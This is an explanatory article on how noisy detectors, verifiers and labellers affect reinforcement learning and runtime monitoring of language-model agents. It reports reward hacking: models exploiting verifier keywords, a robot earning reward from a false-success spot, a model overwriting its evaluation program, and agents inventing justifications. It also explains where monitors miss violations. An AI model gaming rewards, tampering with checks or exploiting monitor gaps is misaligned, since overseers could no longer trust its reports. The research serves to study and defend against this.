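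Real training has a limited budget, and many methods also penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that under these conditions random errors lower the final accuracy too. False positives also lower the final score more than false negatives do at the same value of 1 − f − g. In experiments by Rad and colleagues, the final score was 20.8 without noise. When 1 − f − g was 0.3, the score was 16.0 if most errors were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives.

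The condition concerns errors in the verdict, and constant error rates per step do not guarantee that it holds. Suppose the robot can attempt a difficult delivery that ends the run after 100 steps and succeeds 60% of the time, or it can wander for 2,000 steps without delivering anything. With α = 0.001 and independent errors, the delivery policy is reported to satisfy the specification in about 64% of runs and the wandering policy in about 86%. The wandering policy scores higher because its longer runs allow more chances for a false success.

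### Reward machines with noisy labels

Experiments on label noise differ in whether the noise is present during training. Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with correct labels and a correct reward machine, then added noise at test time. At each step, with a fixed probability, the noise removed one reported proposition or replaced it with a random one. In one task, the agent presses a button and looks for the cookie that appears in one of two rooms. In the other, it reads an instruction and must collect the matching symbol in the right room.

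| Probability of a wrong label per step | Success, cookie task | Success, symbol task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 61.4% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 92.9% |

Successful runs in the cookie task took about 37 steps at 10% noise. About 98% of runs of that length contain at least one wrong label, but only 16% of runs failed, so most errors did not cause a run to fail.

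Agents in the cookie task failed by running out of time, while agents in the symbol task always failed by collecting a wrong symbol. Nodari and Cerutti explain that a wrong label at the moment the agent reads its instruction moves the reward machine into the branch for another task, and later correct labels cannot return it to the right branch. Random noise seldom affects that step, but an attacker could target it.

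For a bachelor's thesis, Andro Erdelez trained agents with the algorithms of Toro Icarte and colleagues, replacing each detected event with a random one with a probability between 0% and 90%. In the office grid, performance mostly declined gradually as noise increased. In a harder grid, the agent had to collect a ring and a key, use each in the right place, and leave without meeting an orc. There, 10% noise sharply reduced the score of every algorithm that could learn the task without noise, and the worst affected lost about 0.7 on a scale where the best policy scores 1. The score is the reward machine's output, which is computed from the noisy labels, so the drop reflects both worse behaviour and errors in the reward.

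A belief over automaton states does not by itself remove the incentive to produce false reports. Parac and colleagues reward the agent for each increase in its belief that the task is complete and penalise each increase in its belief that the task has failed. Without discounting, these rewards and penalties add up to the change in the two beliefs over the run. If repeated reports from the same spot inflate the belief, as they did when the agent pushed against a wall, the agent is rewarded for staying there.

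The detectors that Parac and colleagues trained on 1,000 random episodes also limited what agents could learn. Even with a handcrafted reward machine, agents settled below the best possible performance because the labels were poor. Agents that had to learn the machine did only slightly worse.

### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

The largest body of evidence on wrong rewards comes from language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers a question and a program called a verifier checks whether the answer is correct. The verifier is a detector that evaluates one proposition once per run, so a detection error is also a verdict error.

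In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers. They had a perfect verifier for this task and built specific errors into it. The table shows how often the trained models answered new problems correctly on a single attempt.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
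| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The keyword "python" was so harmful because the models learned to write code-like text followed by an invented output, and stopped doing the arithmetic. A model can begin with "Certainly" and still calculate correctly, so that keyword stopped progress early without destroying the skill.

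The error rates at the start of training did not predict these results. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. Egashira and colleagues then halved the tolerance by accepting only errors on one side of the correct answer. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the final result worse, apparently because the reward now pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

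The false-negative rate can change just as much. One verifier rejected every answer in English, so its false-negative rate began near 100%. The rate fell quickly once the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. The model still learned the task, but with a delay.

A false positive is harmless if the policy never produces the output that triggers it. One instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned normally even though the verifier would have rewarded the word. Models also stopped exploiting the keyword when it was rewarded only half the time.

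These errors were artificial, but real verifiers make errors of both kinds. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Cai and colleagues on a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language-model verifier had a false-negative rate of 16.2% and a false-positive rate of 33.6%. In another study they cite, a judge accepted answers that opened with a phrase typical of reasoning. The policy learned to exploit this, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

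Not every systematic error leads to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs pass. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow in any of three model families and fell in one. The errors were concentrated on particular problems, and a bug that passes the tests for one problem usually doesn't help with the next. Unlike the robot, which can drive to its alcove on every run, the model could not choose which problem it received. However, the averages don't show that nearly half of the wrongly given reward went to real bugs.

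### Measuring errors on the policy's own runs

Since the loss bound depends on D(π̂), the most direct remedy is to measure errors on the trained policy. For false successes, people only need to check runs that the detector reported as successful. If half of those are false, the chance that ten random checks find none is less than 1 in 1,000. As before, certifying that fewer than 1% are false takes 299 checks without an error.

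This result no longer applies once training continues. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They cite a verifier, tested outside reinforcement learning, whose false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers became stronger.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a second verifier. Suppose the main verifier accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and the second verifier overturns 6 of 60 sampled rejections. This suggests that the main verifier missed 60 of 460 correct answers, a false-negative rate of 13%. But the method counts all 400 accepted answers as correct, so it cannot detect a policy that exploits false positives.

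If the error rates are known, the earlier correction for the violation rate also works on a single reward r of 0 or 1. Cai and colleagues replace r with (r − α) / (1 − α − β), which equals the true reward on average, provided the rates are the same for all answers. The correction doesn't help with the alcove, because it gives every reported success the same reward, so the alcove still earns more on average than a real delivery that sometimes fails.

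Occasional checks by a trusted source change the incentives. Suppose a person scores a random share c of the runs and the camera scores the rest. Going only to the alcove then earns 1 − c on average, while going straight to deliver the medicine earns its true success rate S. If time allows, the robot can do better by stopping at the alcove and then delivering the medicine, which earns 1 − c + cS. The best policy now delivers the medicine, but with c = 10% and S = 95%, the delivery adds only 9.5 percentage points to the average reward, so the robot may be slow to learn it.

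Egashira and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they used the perfect verifier at regular intervals. Using it on one step in ten prevented most of the damage from "Certainly", but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it on every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Retraining and penalties

Developers can also add images of the alcove to the camera's training data. This removes one known error, but the next policy trained against the new camera may find another. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that researchers retrained on the phrases that had fooled it. False positives during training fell from an average of 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses recurred. A fresh search still found phrases that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so developers have to repeat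 the search after each retraining.

Penalising uncertain detections works only if the detector's confidence is low where it is wrong. If a camera's confidence is 99% for the alcove and 80% for the real desk in poor light, the penalty favours the alcove. The penalty can also keep the robot away from places it needs to visit. Parac and colleagues tested a stricter version, which ignores every detection below a confidence threshold, with sensors that were all 80% reliable. Agents learned well with a threshold of 0.7, but learned nothing with 0.9 because the system rejected every detection.

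A penalty can be more effective if it relies on information other than the detector's confidence. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model could overwrite the program that evaluated its code, and it learned to do so in 99.9% of cases. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied such shortcuts, and they reduced the reward whenever the pattern was strong. Cheating fell to 24.9%, and the share of correct solutions rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

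## Language models as proposition detectors

The verifiers in the training experiments judged one answer per run. Auditing a language-model agent is harder because its transcript may contain hundreds of messages and tool calls, and a rule such as "do not ship the product until payment is confirmed" concerns their order. An auditor can give a second model the whole transcript and ask it for a verdict. Alternatively, the second model can only label each step, for example by whether a message confirms payment, while a formal monitor uses the labels to check whether the order of steps follows the rule.

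In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) argued that the monitor should stay formal even where language models assist it, because nobody can trust a model's output without checking it. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith tested this division of work with TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), a method that uses the language model to detect propositions.

### Rewriting the rule after every step

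TRAC does not build an automaton. After each step, it rewrites the rule into a new formula that the rest of the run has to satisfy. This technique is called formula progression, and it works as follows:

- A proposition becomes "true" if the label set contains it and "false" if not.
- X φ becomes φ.
- F φ becomes "φ progressed, or F φ". Either φ comes true from this step, or the demand remains.
- G φ becomes "φ progressed, and G φ".
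- φ U ψ becomes "ψ progressed, or both φ progressed and φ U ψ".

"And", "or" and "not" stay in place, and TRAC progresses the parts they connect.

The paper's example is F(pickup ∧ X F putdown), which means that the agent must pick something up and put it down at a later step. Suppose the agent does this in two steps:

1. The label set is {pickup}. The part in brackets becomes F putdown, so the whole formula becomes "F putdown, or F(pickup ∧ X F putdown)". The second alternative can only hold if the first does, so this simplifies to F putdown.
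2. The label set is {putdown}. F putdown becomes "true", and the monitor reports that the rule is satisfied.

If the model misses the pickup at step 1, the formula doesn't change. The putdown at step 2 doesn't change it either, because the monitor has not recorded a pickup. The verdict stays undecided, although the agent has satisfied the rule.

The remaining formula replaces the automaton state, with "true" and "false" as the absorbing states. An auditor can read it to see what the agent still has to do, and can add or remove a rule during a run without constructing a new automaton. But progression sometimes reaches a final verdict late or never. The rule "G ¬p and F p" can't be satisfied, but it progresses to itself for as long as p doesn't occur, so the monitor keeps outputting "undecided". Such formulas seldom occur in practice.

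Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith proved that TRAC is sound, meaning that if it reports a violation, no continuation of the run could satisfy the rule, and if it reports satisfaction, no continuation could violate it. The theorem assumes a perfect labelling function. If the function makes errors, TRAC's verdict is still correct for the detected trace, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is correct for the true trace. Only experiments can show how well the method works with real labels.

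### Auditing trucks, kitchens and laboratories

These experiments used logs from several language-model agents in three text environments. The agents were told to follow the rules but sometimes broke them. The last column shows how accurately six models labelled individual propositions.

| Environment | Agent's task | One of the rules | Number of rules | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks | deliver 20 packages | deliver package 2 before package 1 | 27 | 77–79% |
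| TextWorld | prepare a meal | examine an item right after taking it | 4 | 87–99% |
| ScienceWorld | measure a temperature | go through a door right after opening it | 5 | 98–99% |

The six models ranged from Qwen 2.5 7B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each one audited the same logs in four ways:

- as a judge that received the log and the rules in plain English;
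- as a judge that also received examples of compliance and violation for each rule;
- as a judge that received the examples and the true propositions at every step;
- as a labeller for TRAC.

The researchers computed F1 scores over 40 runs. They obtained the correct answers by running TRAC itself on perfect labels, which a program extracted from each environment's state.

TRAC with a language model as labeller had the highest F1 scores in all three environments. Even with the smallest labelling models, TRAC scored higher than the largest models acting as judges. The third kind of judge was given every true proposition, and TRAC with the same information would score 1 by construction. This information did not reliably improve the judges' scores, so much of their difficulty lay in combining facts over time rather than recognising them.

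The scoring gave TRAC some advantage. The version of TRAC in this experiment restarts a rule after each final verdict, and the correct answers follow the same convention. The judges' instructions did not mention this convention, so a judge that counted repeated violations in another sensible way would have lost points. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may judge better.

The environments were also easy to label, since a program can look up whether a package is on the truck. But one of the paper's own example rules is that a chatbot should greet every customer warmly, and people may disagree about what counts as warm. In that case, even the true trace is open to dispute.

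The experiment also did not test whether a model can write the rules. The researchers compiled the truck rules automatically from a planning competition's format and translated the others by hand. A mistranslated rule can produce wrong verdicts even when every label is correct. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

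### Distance, constraints and propositions

To find out what makes whole transcripts hard to judge, the researchers generated artificial ones. Each step was a sentence about a randomly chosen animal, shape, colour and number, so the labels were hard to misread and the next step could not be predicted. Half the transcripts satisfied the rule, so guessing would score 50%.

The simple rule, like the pickup example, required A to happen and B to happen at some later step. Any one of 16 different sequences of events satisfied the complex rule.

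| What increased | Range | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps between the relevant events | 1 to 1,000 | smaller models got worse from about 10 steps and ended near guessing; the strongest stayed accurate | the strongest models got worse too; smaller ones fell to guessing |
| Rules to check at once | 1 to 20 | accuracy fell, mostly for smaller models | accuracy also fell for the strongest models |
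| Propositions per step | one described object to several | smaller models got worse; the strongest stayed accurate | the strongest models got worse too |

Rewording the rule more precisely, or adding the LTL formula to the prompt, did not reliably help.

The test with more rules is harder to interpret than the others because, for the complex rule, the typical distance between events also changed, from about 23 steps with one rule to 117 with five and 40 with twenty. Some of the decline between one rule and five may come from distance. The models also had to answer without tools. An agent that could write a short program to check the order of events would avoid much of the difficulty, and the paper lists such programs as future work.

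None of these problems affects the monitor, which makes no mistakes at any distance if its labels are correct. The labeller avoids the problem of distance only if the step it is labelling contains enough information to decide the label. Whether "he agreed" confirms a payment can depend on a message from fifty steps earlier, and the labeller then has to search the history just as a judge would.

### Four thousand judgements

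Suppose a model labels 20 propositions at each of 200 steps. That is 4,000 judgements. If each is wrong independently with probability 0.1%, the probability of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.999^4000 ≈ 98%.

In transcripts of this size, even a model ten times more accurate than the best in the experiments would therefore rarely achieve the perfect labelling that the soundness theorem requires.

Although 98% of the transcripts contain a wrong label, far fewer verdicts need be wrong, because many wrong labels don't change a verdict. For example, the 20 propositions could be divided among ten rules of the form "every request is answered", with 20 quiet steps after the last request or answer under each rule. By the earlier bounds for this kind of rule, each verdict has at most a 0.1% + 21 × 0.1%, or 2.2%, probability of being wrong. The probability that any of the ten verdicts is wrong is then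 at most 22%.

Rules of the form "never p" don't have this protection. If the 20 propositions are each in their own rule of this form and the agent follows all 20 rules, 98% of the transcripts receive at least one wrong verdict.

The actual error rates were much higher than 0.1%. At 2%, a typical rate for the better labellers in TextWorld and ScienceWorld, the 4,000 judgements would contain 80 mistakes on average, and the bound for a single request rule would rise from 2.2% to 44%. In IPC-Trucks, more than a fifth of the labels were wrong, yet TRAC still did better than the judges. Many of those errors probably involved propositions that didn't affect a verdict at that step.

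All six models also had nearly the same accuracy in IPC-Trucks despite their very different sizes, which suggests that their errors have a common cause. The question in the labelling prompt is whether an action satisfies a proposition, but the true labels come from the full state of the environment. For example, the text of "load package 5 into area 2" doesn't show whether area 1 is free. If this missing information caused most of the errors, neither a larger model nor repeated voting would remove them, but adding the current state to the prompt might.

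### Starting again after every verdict

In its basic form, TRAC stops at the first final verdict, so one false report can permanently mark a long transcript as a violation. The version with resets reports the verdict, restores the original formula and continues. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* recommends this version for noisy labels and for auditors who want to know how often an agent breaks a rule.

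Under the zone rule, each report of *zone* now counts as one violation instead of triggering a single permanent alarm. For a robot that never enters the patient zone, the expected number of false violations is Tα, which grows in proportion to the length of the run. At α = 0.001, this is one in 1,000 steps and ten in 10,000.

The count is still more useful than the alarm, which would go off in nearly every safe run of 10,000 steps. An operator who knows α can compare the number of reports with the ten expected from errors alone. Forty reports would be good evidence of real violations if the errors are independent.

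If errors come in bursts of 20 steps on average, about 95% of safe 1,000-step runs have a count of zero and the others average about 20. A real five-step visit to the zone also counts as five violations, so the count measures time in the zone rather than the number of entries.

Resets can also delete obligations that haven't yet been met. For example, a ScienceWorld rule requires an agent to go through a door right after opening it, G(open → X through). If the agent opens a door at step 1, opens another at step 2 and looks around at step 3, it breaks the rule twice. The monitor reports the first violation at step 2 and restores the original formula, which doesn't record that a door was opened at that step. It therefore misses the second violation, even with perfect labels. The F1 scores don't count these misses as errors, because the correct answers came from a monitor that resets in the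 same way.

The loss is greater if an auditor joins several rules into one formula, because a false report of *zone* would then also erase an unanswered request under another rule. Keeping a separate formula for each rule prevents this.

TRAC resets the monitor after "satisfied" as well as "violated", which would not work for the ward rule. When a nurse gives permission, permit R ¬ward becomes "true", the monitor reports satisfaction, and the reset returns it to waiting for permission. It would then report a violation every time the robot entered the ward with permission. Resetting only after violations would solve this, but a false report of permission would then last for the rest of the run.

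Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, warns that resets can erase approvals and revocations that later verdicts depend on, and recommends checking each action against the history instead. For the ward, the check would be "if the robot is in the ward now, someone gave permission earlier". This check can fail at one step and pass at a later one without erasing any of the history.

Ferrando's example rules also limit how old an approval may be, so false approvals expire too. In the earlier example, a recogniser with α = 1% had a 45% probability of hiding an unlawful entry after 60 steps of waiting. If an approval is valid for only six steps, the probability falls to 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.9%. Genuine approvals expire just as quickly, so staff would have to give them shortly before the robot enters.

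### Propositions from application code

Some labels don't require a language model. For example, when an agent calls a tool that transfers money, the software around the agent can record the call directly. Several designs from October 2026 take most or all of their propositions from such records.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues audited thousands of recorded agent runs without any model. Their program sorts tool calls into classes such as "destructive" or "financial" by keywords in the tools' names. The program had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.84 on 54 names that people had classified by hand, so labels from code also contain errors. In an early version, the keyword "ack", meant to find acknowledgements, also matched tools for the messaging service Slack.

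A misclassified tool gets the wrong label at every call. Such errors are easy to reproduce, and one correction fixes them in every log. On AgentDojo, a collection of attacks on tool-using agents, the share of harmless runs that raised an alarm ranged from 26% to 44%, depending on which of four classifications was used.

A larger problem was that the rules required an approval before any risky action, but none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained one. Each run has only one user message, at the start, so the user can never approve what the agent proposes. The rule against risky actions without approval therefore prohibited all risky actions in effect, and it raised an alarm in 70% of successful attacks and 29% of harmless runs.

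Users usually give approval in words. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. In 52.5% of them, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything, but none of the 26 tools records approvals. A labeller that reads only tool names would miss all of these permissions, a false-negative rate of 100%.

Ferrando solves this by making approval a separate operation. In his example, an agent responds to computer incidents, and application code checks each approval and classifies the content of each report. The agent's claim that someone approved an action does not count as evidence. He tested the design on seven scripted workflows containing six unsafe requests. The temporal monitor missed two. One was a report to a forbidden destination, which the monitor's rule did not cover. The other contained a secret, but the application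 code had labelled it harmless. A second monitor that read the text of each report caught both.

Correct labels can also be too coarse to reveal a violation. In another of Ferrando's tests, someone approved a report on one incident and the agent sent a report on a different one. With the incident numbers removed, the monitor received an approval followed by a report and detected no violation. Filtering out irrelevant events can cause a similar error if the rule counts steps, because it makes an old approval appear more recent.

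*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses both tool calls and a language model to detect propositions. Its system checks agents against written procedures, such as a company's rules for booking travel. Tool calls and their results determine most propositions, such as whether the agent checked the distance before it booked a flight. The system keeps a separate record for each route. The language model interprets only the task description and any tool outputs in ordinary language.

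This can considerably reduce the number of fallible judgements. Suppose code supplies 17 of the 20 propositions without error, and the model labels the other three only when one of ten new texts arrives. The model then makes 30 judgements instead of 4,000. At an error rate of 0.1% per judgement, the probability of at least one mistake falls from 98% to 3%. With 30 judgements and an error rate of 2%, the probability is 45%.

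The remaining judgements may be the most sensitive, since permissions and justifications usually appear in text and falsely reporting either can hide a violation. Agents in the travel task often invented an "urgent reason" to book business class. A labeller that accepted the agent's own messages as evidence would record the reason as real. Anand and colleagues' labeller interprets the original request and the tools' replies instead.
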